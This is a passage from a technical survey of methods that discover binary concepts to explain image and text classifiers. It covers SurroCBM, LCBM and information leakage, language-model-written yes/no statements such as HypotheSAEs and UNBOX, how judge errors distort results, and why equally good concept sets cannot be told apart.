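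*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains several black-box classifiers of the same images with one set of concepts. Its surrogate model uses the latent variables of a variational autoencoder as the concepts. A mask of zeros and ones, with a row for each concept and a column for each classifier, selects which concepts each classifier needs. For each classifier, a soft decision tree then predicts that classifier's output from the selected concepts. Each node in the tree uses a weighted sum of concept values to compute the probability of sending the image left or right. Unlike a firm decision, this probability lets gradients through.

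Besides the autoencoder's usual loss, training minimises the difference between the surrogate's outputs and the classifiers' outputs, and three penalties for explanations that are hard to follow. The penalties are for complicated trees, masks that select many concepts, and total correlation, which measures how far the concepts are from being statistically independent. Tran and colleagues had argued against assuming independence, but the last penalty suits this experiment because each image shows three handwritten digits side by side, and the digits needn't be related.

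Each digit was a 0, 1 or 5. The surrogate had six concepts for explaining four classifiers. One classifier checked whether the second and third digits were the same. The mask selected two concepts for this classifier, and changing them in the decoder changed the second and third digits. The explanation is correct, because these are the digits the classifier compares.

The mask is binary, but the concepts are continuous. A 1 in the mask means that a classifier uses a concept, whatever image it receives, not that an image has the concept. As the concept for the third digit increases, the decoder draws first a 0, then a 5, then a 1, so an image can't be said to have or lack the concept. Each node of the tree tests whether a weighted sum of concepts exceeds a threshold, for example whether 0.8 times the second digit's value minus 0.5 times the third's is above 0.2. The test has a yes/no answer,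 but few people would count it as an explanation.

After initial training, Pan and colleagues improve the surrogate with images from its own decoder. They draw values for the concepts that a classifier uses, combine each draw with several random settings of the remaining concepts, decode the results, and ask the classifier for its outputs. This supplies as many examples as they want and shows the surrogate which differences don't matter. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy, which they treat as its fidelity to the classifiers. (The paper numbers the classifiers differently in its text and its table, so it is safer to go by their descriptions.)

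| What the classifier predicts | Concepts used | Nodes in the tree | Before generated images | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Second and third digits the same | 2 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

The generated images helped most with the sum, but the surrogate still gets more than a quarter of the sums wrong. The tree seems to cause more of these errors than misread digits do. If the surrogate read each digit correctly 96% of the time and then added perfectly, it would get $0.96^3 \approx 88\%$ of the sums right. Three digits with three possible values allow 27 combinations, and a tree with 27 nodes has 28 endpoints, so this tree resembles a lookup table more than the rule "add the digits". A rule that is short in one kind of model can be long in another, and then the surrogate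 is neither faithful nor readable.

Pan and colleagues also explained two classifiers that had not been used to find the concepts. They kept the concepts fixed and trained only a new column of the mask and a new tree. Accuracy was 92.0% for the classifier that needed one concept and 67.0% for the one that needed three.

### LCBM: a vector behind every bit

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) presents the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM). Its concepts are again binary, but each also has a vector. In the paper's example of a "vehicle" concept, the bit can record that there is a vehicle, and the vector can add its colour and size.

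An image first goes through a pretrained network that stays unchanged. For each concept $j$, a small network turns the result into a vector $\mathbf{c}_j$ of 128 numbers. The model compares this vector with a learned prototype $\mathbf{t}_j$ and gives the concept a probability of being present:

$$\pi_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathbf{c}_j \cdot \mathbf{t}_j)$$

A random draw with this probability gives the bit $\hat c_j$. As in the on/off model, training uses a relaxed version of the draw. The score for class $i$ is then a weighted sum of the bits, with weights that a further network $\phi_i$ computes from the vectors:

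$$\text{score}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\hat c_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \phi_i(\mathbf{c}_j)$$

LCBM also trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the products $\hat c_j \mathbf{c}_j$. Each product has the same form as the product of switch and variant in the model of Tran and colleagues, but contains 128 numbers instead of one. Tran and colleagues train the variants not to affect the classifier's decision, whereas LCBM trains the vectors to help predict the class.

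The training objective has a term for reconstructing the image, a term for predicting the class, and a term that keeps the concepts close to a prior for how often each one should be present. If the prior were 20% and the penalty applied to each image separately, as it does in the on/off model, the penalty would be lowest when the model gave each concept 20% confidence in every image. A concept that was definitely present in a fifth of the images and definitely absent from the rest would match the prior overall but still be penalized, by 2.32 bits for each image that has it and 0.32 bits for each that lacks it, an average of 0.72 bits.

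De Santis and colleagues instead average the probabilities over a batch of images and compare only the average with the prior. The clear concept and the vague one both average 20%, so neither is penalized. The batch-level prior therefore allows clear concepts but doesn't favor them over vague ones, and the other two terms have to make the concepts clear. The prior also discourages rare concepts, since one that is present in 1% of images would incur a penalty of 0.26 bits.

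### Results on seven datasets

De Santis and colleagues compared LCBM with an unrestricted network and with five concept-based models on seven image datasets. The table shows the results with ResNet-18 as the pretrained network.

| Images | Classes | Concepts | Unrestricted network | LCBM | Best other concept-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, odd or even | 2 | 10 | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
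| Sum of two digits | 19 | 10 | 73.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 10 | 15 | 81.5% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, more classes) | 100 | 20 | 59.5% | 57.9% | 50.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet (varied photographs) | 200 | 30 | 57.6% | 57.8% | 43.1% |
| Skin lesions | 4 | 14 | 82.2% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 112 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 58.8% |

On six of the collections, LCBM loses less than 1–2% against the unrestricted network, as the paper claims it always does, but on the birds it loses 7.4 percentage points. With a vision transformer as the pretrained network, the loss was only 0.6 points on the birds but 2.8 on the sum of two digits. On Tiny ImageNet, LCBM used 30 concepts for 200 classes and matched the unrestricted network, while the best other concept-based model was almost 15 points behind.

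When the task was only to tell odd digits from even ones, LCBM's ten concepts were the ten digits. One bit would have been enough for the task, so the extra detail probably came largely from the reconstruction term. For datasets with human concept labels, De Santis and colleagues matched each label to the closest learned concept and calculated an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.88 for the odd and even digits, but 0.60 for CIFAR-100 and 0.55 for birds. Even these lower scores were as good as or better than those of the other models.

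### What one bit loses

A classifier that sees only bits must give the same output to any two images with the same bits. On CIFAR-100, many of LCBM's concepts resemble broad groups, such as large carnivores, aquatic animals and flowers. Suppose for simplicity that there were 20 such groups of five equally common classes, and that every image had only the concept for its own group. The bits would then narrow an image down to five classes, so a classifier that saw only the bits could be right at most 20% of the time, compared with LCBM's actual accuracy of 58%.

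The real concepts overlap, and some describe backgrounds, so their bits carry more information than this. In principle, 20 bits could give each of 100 classes a unique code. But codes that separate every class tend to rely on arbitrary concepts, such as "the animal's number is odd", and the broad groups that people recognise leave many classes with the same code. In LCBM, the vectors can provide the information that distinguishes these classes. De Santis and colleagues credit the vectors for the higher accuracy, and found in a separate test that accuracy rose with vector length until it levelled off.

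One could instead add separate concepts for stripes, manes and spots to the list. This would make the added detail visible, but the explanation would be longer and naming the concepts would take more work.

### Local linearity and what it discloses

De Santis and colleagues argue that LCBM stays interpretable because its prediction is linear in the concepts for any one image, though the weights vary between images. The class score is exactly the sum of the weights of the concepts present. In one of their examples, the model recognises a bird called a hooded merganser from an orange wing, a crest and a black beak. In another, a truck concept comes on by mistake in a picture of a turtle, and the explanation shows that it counted against "turtle". A user can see such a mistake at once, which is an advantage over a network with no concepts.

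This argument is weaker than it seems, because local linearity alone does not rule out an opaque model. If an LCBM has a single concept that is always present, its score for class $i$ is $\phi_i(\mathbf{c}_1)$, the output of a neural network that takes 128 numbers as input and can be as opaque as any other. The prediction is still a linear combination of concepts, with one term. How much an explanation reveals therefore depends on how much of the decision is in the weights.

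Little in the model restricts a vector to information about its concept. The probability $\pi_j$ depends only on the product of the vector with the prototype, so a change at right angles to the prototype doesn't affect the bit, which leaves 127 of the vector's 128 dimensions free. Each vector is also computed from features of the whole image, so the vector for "crest" may hold information about the bird's feet or the water around it. The explanation would then show the crest contributing 4 points to "hooded merganser" when those points came from something else.

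Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept itself. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that even concepts represented by single numbers between 0 and 1, instead of vectors, leak information that bits don't, and that this happens when the concepts are learned before anyone has considered the final task.

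Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, studied leakage in concept embedding models, which also represent concepts by vectors but learn them from labels. Classification accuracy was higher when the vectors contained more information about the class, but was unrelated to how accurately the model predicted the concepts. They also cite an earlier result on bird photographs, in which removing up to 90% of the labelled concepts left accuracy practically unchanged. If a tenth of the concepts do as well as all of them, accuracy can't depend on the listed concepts. Parisini and colleagues didn't test LCBM, whose weights and decoder work differently, so their results only give a reason to suspect that it has the same problem.

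They point out that leakage is impossible by definition if a model learns its concepts separately from the task and rounds them to 0 or 1. EDUCE meets only the second condition. Unsupervised discovery also makes leakage harder to define, since there are no correct concept labels to compare with. The closest substitute is the name a person gives the concept. If a bit named "crest" is also 1 for certain kinds of water, the name is wrong, even though the model has passed on only that bit.

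*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues for allowing some leakage. When the concepts are too few to determine the class, a model that uses only them has to be inaccurate, and excluding other information doesn't make its explanations more complete. In an experiment with bird species and only 22 labelled concepts, a model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values was 73.3% accurate and predicted the labelled concepts about equally well. On average, about 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models. Two models without leakage that started from different random weights shared about 4.5, so the leaky model seems to have used the concepts in much the same way.

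This is a good argument for using such models, provided users know the explanation is partial. But it isn't evidence for LCBM. The leaky model behaved well because its training repeatedly set the concepts to their correct values and required a correct prediction. Without that training, the overlap in the five largest weights was only 2.0. LCBM can't be trained this way because it has no correct concept values to use.

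### Interventions and a study with 72 people

To test whether the concepts affect LCBM's predictions, De Santis and colleagues flipped bits at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. Flipping a bit to 1 also replaces the concept's vector with the prototype, much as the on/off model adds a typical stroke. Accuracy fell sharply on five of the seven collections. De Santis and colleagues describe the effect as small for skin lesions and for odd and even digits, although they also report that accuracy on the digits fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

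But turning off a bit also removes the vector, because the model multiplies the weight by the bit. If the vector for "crest" carries information about the whole bird, all of that information disappears too. So the fall in accuracy shows that the model needs the bit and the vector together, but it can't show that the model needs the property in the concept's name.

One could separate the two by leaving every bit as it is and replacing every vector with its prototype. The weights $\phi_i(\mathbf{t}_j)$ would then be the same for all images, and LCBM would become a plain linear classifier of bits, like the last step of EDUCE. Its accuracy would show how much of the decision the bits can support. Since the weight networks may never have been given exact prototypes in training, it would be fairer to train new fixed weights on the same bits. An explanation in terms of "has" and "lacks" would cover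 most of what the model does if accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 58% to 50%, but little of it if accuracy dropped to 20%.

De Santis and colleagues also compared LCBM's concepts with those of BotCL, an earlier unsupervised model, in a study with 72 people. Each participant answered 18 questions, nine about each model. Some questions showed five images and asked which one didn't belong. Others showed four images of a concept and asked for a fifth, or asked for a name of one or two words. Participants did better with LCBM's concepts. The largest gains were 25 percentage points at finding the odd image out and 64 at completing the set. Different people also gave more similar names to LCBM's concepts.

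The pictures came from dictionaries of the images that activate each concept most strongly, so the study shows that people can see what the clearest examples of a concept have in common. It doesn't cover borderline images, where the choice between 0 and 1 is hardest, and participants didn't answer questions about the vectors or predict the model's output.

### Strict bits without the loss of accuracy

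*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) trains an image classifier with a smooth approximation of a step function in its concept layer. After training, it replaces the approximation with the real step function, so the last part of the model receives only zeros and ones. The paper reports no loss of accuracy and takes this as a sign that the concepts are complete.

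Completeness is easy to achieve, though, because arbitrary code numbers for the classes are also complete. They would also meet the paper's other two requirements, that concepts be binary and that images of the same class tend to share the same values. An AI model interprets the concepts afterwards, and it may give a plausible name to a code that has no meaning.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) names the candidate concepts before training the concept layer. A model then annotates a sample of images with whether each named concept is present, and the concept layer learns from these annotations. A concept that is really an arbitrary code should be hard to learn this way, because the annotations are based on its name rather than on the code. The annotations also provide a reference for what each concept is supposed to mean, which LCBM lacks, but this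 reference is only as reliable as the model that made them.

*AnyBottle* (2026) addresses the number of concepts instead. It trains a black-box classifier as a teacher and builds the concept layer one concept at a time. At each step, it draws candidates from inputs on which the layered model and the teacher disagree, and adds the concept that best explains the current mistakes. The finished model can predict from the first *k* concepts, for any *k*, so it uses few concepts for easy inputs and more for hard ones. On six image and two text datasets, its accuracy stays close to the black box's, and it uses fewer concepts than earlier methods that need no labels.

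## Concepts written as yes/no statements by language models

With most discovery methods, a person must examine pictures or excerpts to work out what each concept means. A language model can instead write each concept as a statement that is true or false of an input, such as "mentions a refund", so the concept has a name and is binary from the start.

Suppose a classifier sorts customer emails into "urgent" and "routine". Explaining it with statements takes four steps:

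1. A language model reads some of the emails and proposes statements.
2. A judge, usually also a language model, decides whether each statement is true of each email. This gives one bit per statement and email.
3. A simple model, such as a logistic regression, predicts the classifier's output from the bits. Statements that don't improve the prediction drop out.
4. The judge applies the remaining statements to new emails, to check that they still predict the output.

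The second step takes the most computation. Testing 1,000 statements on 100,000 emails requires 100 million judgements, so a method needs some way to find promising statements before running the judge.

### Searching with vectors first

Gradient descent can't improve a sentence directly because a sentence can't change gradually. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore optimize a vector $v_k$ in place of each statement $k$ before they look for words. A pretrained network turns each text $x$ into an embedding $e_x$, a vector that represents its meaning, and the dot product $v_k \cdot e_x$ replaces the statement's value of 0 or 1. Gradient descent can then adjust $v_k$ until the dot products predict the classes well.

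A language model then receives texts sorted by their products and proposes statements that explain which texts come late in the list. The method keeps the five candidates whose 0s and 1s correlate best with the products, then chooses the one that fits the data best. Over ten further rounds, it removes the least useful statement and searches for a better replacement.

Zhong and colleagues tested this method on 5,000 newspaper articles in 20 classes. Three known statements defined each class, for example that the article is about sports, is set in Japan and is in English. The statements the method found matched the known ones with an average F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.51 when a language model proposed statements directly. Removing the vectors lowered the score to 0.68, and removing the further rounds of replacement lowered it to 0.58, so those rounds helped more than the vectors did.

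Zhong and colleagues also applied the method to people's votes on which of two chatbots, Llama-3-70B or Claude 3 Opus, gave the better answer. Llama did better when the query "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse when it "contains code snippets". In both cases the target was a label that came with the data or a human preference, not a classifier's output. They note that the method is slow, because the judge must assess every text for every candidate statement, and that its statements are sometimes redundant.

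### HypotheSAEs: from sparse features to sentences

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) uses the judge much less. Its method, HypotheSAEs, starts from text embeddings, each made of 1,536 numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each embedding from a small number of active features, out of about a thousand. Any one text expresses only a few of all possible ideas, and the features often match such ideas.

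A regression then predicts the target from the features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. HypotheSAEs adjusts the penalty until the desired number of features remains, usually 20. For each feature, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference in a sentence. It does this three times, and GPT-4o-mini judges 200 texts against the three sentences to find the one that best separates strong from weak activation.

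The judge therefore evaluates statements for only 20 features. On a collection of speeches from the US Congress, the whole process took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. The method of Zhong and colleagues took 15 hours and cost about $70, even though it used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches.

The regression selects features before they have names, so a feature may predict the target well while its sentence doesn't. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. They measure how well a binary property $C$ predicts a target $Y$ between 0 and 1 by the separation score

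$$S(C) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C=0]\,\big|.$$

Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature is active and $\hat Z$ be 1 if the sentence is true. Recall is the share of texts with an active feature for which the sentence is true, and precision is the share of texts with a true sentence in which the feature is active. Then

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \;\leq\; \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall},\, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{P(\hat Z=0),\, P(Z=0)\}}.$$

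For example, suppose the feature has a separation score of 0.40, and the feature and the sentence each apply to 10% of texts. If recall and precision are both 0.9, the limit is $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, so the sentence has a score of at least 0.29. If both are 0.7, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.07.

The first of two kinds of test used a target that was positive if a text belonged to any of five topics that people had assigned, and the method had to recover the topics. HypotheSAEs reached F1 scores of 0.58 on encyclopedia articles and 0.67 on congressional bills, compared with 0.15 and 0.32 for the method of Zhong and colleagues. Some of the sentences HypotheSAEs produced were too broad, and others were too narrow, such as "is about a New York State Route" for the topic of roads in the northeastern United States.

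The second kind of test, which had no known answer, used clicks on news headlines, star ratings of restaurants and the party of speakers in Congress as targets. On new data, 45 of HypotheSAEs' 60 statements were significant after a correction for multiple testing, compared with 24 for the method of Zhong and colleagues. Some of the 45 overlap, since six of the 15 significant restaurant statements are about bad staff or service.

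HypoGeniC, a method that asks a language model for statements directly, predicted the restaurant ratings slightly better. But one of its strongest statements was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which mostly restates the rating, much as a concept that replaces a whole E with an A restates the class.

### Replacing people's labels with a classifier's outputs

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that HypotheSAEs explains a labelled collection of texts and doesn't focus on a classification model's behaviour. The same steps could explain a classifier if its outputs replaced the labels as the target $Y$. Without that change, the statements could describe what makes people consider an email urgent, while the classifier uses something else. The change also removes the need for labelled texts, because the classifier can supply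 an output for any email.

Explaining a classifier also raises the standard for a good result. The 20 HypotheSAEs statements together predicted which of two headlines got more clicks with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Clicks depend partly on luck, so no set of statements could predict them perfectly. A classifier normally gives the same output for the same text, so any errors in predicting its output come from gaps in the explanation, the judge's mistakes, or the simplicity of the regression.

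The embedding is another weak point because it comes from a different model than the classifier. If the classifier reacts to a misspelling that barely affects the embedding, no sparse feature will reveal it. Users can still direct the selection towards what they don't yet know. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects features while accounting for other variables the researcher names. If the researcher named the correct label as a variable, the selected features would show where the classifier departs from it.

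Even with the right target, a statement that predicts the decision need not be a reason for it. The separation score resembles the causal measure of Goyal and colleagues, but it compares naturally different texts rather than edited versions of the same text. In the speeches, "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'" had a separation score of 0.30 in favour of Republicans. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, so the phrase may mark whoever was running the day's business. A classifier that predicts the speaker's party might use the phrase or ignore it. Deleting the phrase from a speech and classifying the speech again would show whether the phrase affected the decision for that speech.

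The headline data come closer to an intervention because the website randomly chose which of an article's headlines to show each reader. The random assignment makes it possible to show that the wording affected clicks. But two headlines differ in many ways at once, so the data don't show that mentioning surprise caused the difference.

To test whether "mentions a refund" affects the classifier, a language model could rewrite each email to remove any mention of a refund. The rewriting might also make an angry email calmer, so the judge should check that the other statements keep their values. A second rewrite that keeps the mention would show how much rewriting alone affects the classifier. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Movva and colleagues include such a test in their main experiments, so those experiments only show that the statements are predictive.

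A statement can also describe a feature that changes the classifier's decisions but predicts them poorly overall. If one email in a thousand contains a phrase that always makes the classifier output "urgent", a statement about that phrase hardly improves the regression, and the third step will probably discard it. The selection should therefore keep some statements that are rarely true for testing by intervention.

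### UNBOX: describing image classes from probabilities alone

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, explain an image classifier without any collection of images, using only its output probabilities. For a chosen class, the search repeats these steps:

1. An image generator draws the current description. The first description is "a picture of a random object".
2. The classifier gives the image a probability for the chosen class.
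3. A fixed table turns this number into a short instruction. If the probability has risen above its recent average, the instruction is to continue in the same direction. If it is still very low, the instruction asks for a large change of subject or setting.
4. One language model uses the instruction and a record of earlier attempts to suggest edits, and another rewrites the description in at most 20 words.

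Whenever the probability reaches 1%, the method takes single words from the description and generates an image from each. It returns the five words whose images get the highest probabilities. For the class "dog sled", they might include "huskies" and "snow" as well as "sled". The threshold is low: with 1,000 classes, 1% is ten times the average probability, but the classifier may still give another class a much higher probability.

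The result describes a class rather than an individual image. To get a binary concept, one would turn "snow" into "contains snow" and have a judge apply it to images. The search also looks only for things that raise the score, so its list of single words doesn't show which absences matter.

Carnemolla and colleagues compared UNBOX with three methods that have more access. The scores measure how well the words match the names of 30 classes, the captions of the training images, and the validation images. Each cell lists the ResNet-50 result first and the vision transformer result second.

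| Method | Needs | Class names | Training captions | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and images | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | Nothing | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

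UNBOX scores better than DEXTER throughout, despite having less access to the classifier. On the transformer, it also has the best scores for class names and captions, though WWW is far ahead on validation images. On the ResNet, CLIP-Dissect is clearly better than UNBOX. UNBOX's lead over WWW on class names there is too small to be meaningful, because UNBOX's score had a standard deviation of 0.09 over three runs.

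These scores don't measure how much an explanation tells the user, which matters most. A method that returned "snorkel" for the class "snorkel" would do well on the first test but tell the user nothing. UNBOX found that the ResNet's "snorkel" class responds to water, waves and marine animals, which is more useful but matches the name less well. A low score may come from a bias in the classifier instead of a failure of the method, as Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge, and the score alone doesn't show which.

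Their test on known biases is more informative. Waterbirds is a collection of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Starting from "a picture of a bird", the method found "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used these descriptions to sort the training images into groups, then retrained a classifier to do better on its worst group. Accuracy on that group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with correct group labels. DEXTER reached 90.5%, and LADDER, which uses the training images, reached 92.4%. The method found the bias from the classifier's outputs alone, but the retraining needed the images.

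Generating a picture from the word "water" is a kind of intervention, because the researchers choose the word and observe the classifier's response. But the generator may add a beach or a swimmer, and there is no matching picture without water, so the test shows only that pictures made from the word raise the score, not that water is the cause. The search also takes a lot of compute. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 graphics cards, so a full search of 1,000 steps takes over four hours for one class.

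### When the judge is wrong

Suppose half of all emails mention a refund. The classifier outputs "urgent" for 80% of these and 20% of the others, a gap of 60 percentage points. Suppose also that the judge is right 80% of the time, whether or not an email mentions a refund, and that its errors are unrelated to the classifier's output. Of the emails it marks "yes", 80% really mention a refund, so the share classified as urgent is

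$$0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 68\%.$$

Of the emails it marks "no", 32% are urgent by the same calculation. The gap appears to be 36 points instead of 60, and judging more emails won't correct it.

The judge's errors have a larger effect when a concept is rare. If only 5% of emails mention a refund and the judge is equally accurate, only 17% of the emails it marks "yes" mention one, and the gap of 60 points shrinks to about 10. A useful statement could then fail the third step because of the judge's errors.

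Errors that depend on the class are more dangerous, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose half the emails are classified as urgent, and half of each group mention a refund, so the real gap is zero. The judge's only mistake is marking "yes" on 40% of the urgent emails that don't mention a refund, perhaps because angry emails sound like demands for money. It is right 90% of the time, but 58% of the emails it marks "yes" are urgent, compared with 38% of those it marks "no". A judge whose errors were unrelated to the class would show no gap, even if it were less accurate.

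New data won't reveal this problem if the same judge labels them, because it will repeat its mistakes. In HypotheSAEs, GPT-4o-mini both helped choose the sentences and judged them on the new data. Checking a few hundred judgements by hand would help if researchers calculate the error rates separately for each classifier output. If the rates are the same, they can correct the gap. In the first example, they would divide 36 by 0.6 and recover 60.

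### Concept layers trained on machine-made labels

Concept layers can also be trained on machine-made labels. A post hoc concept bottleneck model adds a concept layer and a new final classifier to a fixed, pretrained network. When nobody has labelled the concepts, a model that handles both images and text can supply the labels.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, work out when errors in such labels do harm. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the machine's label for an image, $c^*(x)$ the correct one and $f(x)$ the network's activations. For common types of concept layer, training on the machine's labels gives the same result as training on correct ones if

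$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0.$$

The condition holds if the labels are correct, or if their errors are unrelated to the activations. Random mistakes then average out, unlike when a regression uses the judge's answers directly. But if the judge labels an input "boat" whenever it detects water, its errors are correlated with the activations for water, and the concept layer learns to predict a boat when there is only water.

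The researchers tested this on artificial pictures of single objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. They compared machine-made labels with correct labels, 25% of which they had flipped at random. In the last column, the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes replaces the trained final classifier.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy of the concept layer | Accuracy with trained final classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
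|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 25% flipped | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The layer still learned the concepts almost perfectly when a quarter of the labels were wrong at random. It did worse with machine-made labels, most clearly with those from CLIP and DINOv3. Training the final classifier masked this problem, because the classifier learned to use whatever information the concept values carried. In another experiment, on photographs, layers of random, meaningless "concepts" were nearly as accurate as layers of the same size with named ones, so high accuracy is not evidence that the names are right.

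Grounding DINO's result shows that concept accuracy can mislead too. Each object has only a few of the listed properties, so a layer that usually predicts "absent" is usually right but can't identify the object. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking imperfect sources of labels by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. That measure ranked Grounding DINO first, although its concepts were almost useless under the correct rule, so the measure can't replace checking the labels themselves. The labelling models were trained mainly on natural images, so their errors may be less severe on ordinary photographs.

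### Names at the price of coverage

A written statement is easier to use than an unlabelled switch or a set of example patches. Anyone can apply "mentions a refund" to a new email, disagree with the judge, or ask for the mention to be removed. A user of StylEx first has to recognise what changed between two pictures, which even experts sometimes couldn't do in the medical study.

But a fluent description may fit badly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that descriptions of a model's parts vary with the prompt and with the model that writes them, and are often too broad. In one experiment, GPT-4 described 307,200 neurons of the older language model GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more out of 1 when another model used them to predict the neurons' activations. Sparse features should be easier to describe than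 single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

Other concepts never get a name. UNBOX struggled with the class "howler monkey", whose pictures contain dense foliage and subtle textures that are hard to describe. Rewording the description hardly changed the classifier's output, so the search had no useful signal. The same would probably happen with a faint scanner mark or a slight colour cast, which are shortcuts that an audit should catch.

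Methods that ask a language model for concepts directly are also limited to the ones it proposes. HypotheSAEs partly avoids this limit because it gets its features from the data and uses the language model only to name them. For this reason, *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones.

To measure how much is lost by putting features into words, one can predict the classifier's output from the full embeddings, from the selected sparse features, and from the judged statements. Suppose these three predictions agree with the classifier on 95%, 90% and 70% of new emails. Most of the loss then occurs between the features and the statements, because the sentences fit the features badly or the judge applies them wrongly. Comparing the judge's answers with hand-checked labels can separate these two causes. If the sentences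 are at fault, the explanation can still list the important features that have no good name and show example emails for them.

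## Testing a discovered set of concepts

All of these methods return concepts even when there are no good ones to find. Before relying on them, a user should ask whether other concepts would fit equally well, whether these reflect what the classifier computes, whether a second search would find them, and whether people can recognise and use them. Researchers have tests for all four questions but designed most of them for concepts measured in degrees, so some need changes for binary concepts.

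### Other concepts that fit equally well

Suppose every picture in a collection shows two shapes, each a circle or a square with equal probability. Let $a$ be 1 if the left shape is a square, $b$ be 1 if the right shape is a square, and $c$ be 1 if the two shapes differ.

| Left and right shape | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle, square | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Square, circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
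| Square, square | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who knows $a$ and $c$ can work out $b$, so $a$ and $c$ describe the pictures as fully as $a$ and $b$ do. Like $a$ and $b$, they are independent and each is 1 half the time. A decoder can learn to draw the pictures from either pair, so we can't use data fit to choose between them. The pair $b$ and $c$ would also work. For three independent bits of this kind, there are 840 equally good sets.

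Suppose a classifier outputs whether the shapes differ. An explanation in terms of $a$ and $b$ needs both concepts, and neither alone shares any information with the output. An explanation in terms of $a$ and $c$ needs only $c$. Both pairs have a joint influence of 1 bit, so training for joint influence wouldn't favour either.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general result of this kind for continuous latent variables. They assume at least two independent variables with a probability density, and a method that sees only unlabelled data. The variables can then be converted, in infinitely many ways, into new ones with the same distribution, such that changing any one of the old variables changes all the new ones. A decoder that first undoes the conversion produces the same images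 with the same probabilities. A method that recovers one set of variables correctly is therefore wrong about the other, and no amount of such data can show which set is the true one. A simple case is a rotation that mixes two stroke variables, which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' objective allows. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would alter, such as uniform ones.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it doesn't show that discovery always fails in practice. A method may favour certain solutions, and the data may happen to match them. Binary concepts can also be easier to identify than continuous ones. If the right shape is a square only 20% of the time, $c$ is 1 in 20% of the pictures with a circle on the left and 80% of those with a square on the left. Then $a$ and $c$ are correlated, so assuming independent concepts favours $a$ and $b$ over $a$ and $c$. A method that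 allows correlated concepts, as Tran and colleagues' does, can't use this correlation to choose between the two pairs.

To see how much the theorem matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six methods with six settings each, from 50 random starts, on seven collections of images for which they knew the true variables. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the true variables. A model with bad settings could easily beat one with the best settings if it had a luckier random start. Settings that had worked well on another collection beat randomly chosen ones only 59.3% of the time. Quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, were hardly correlated with success,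 and the researchers found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels. The on/off model could have similar problems, but these results don't measure its performance, because none of the methods tested had a classifier to guide it.

A classifier's outputs can settle part of the question by showing that $c$ alone is enough to predict whether the shapes differ. But the outputs would not help if the classifier had a separate class for each of the four pictures, because all three pairs would then determine the class completely, and each bit would share 1 bit of information with it.

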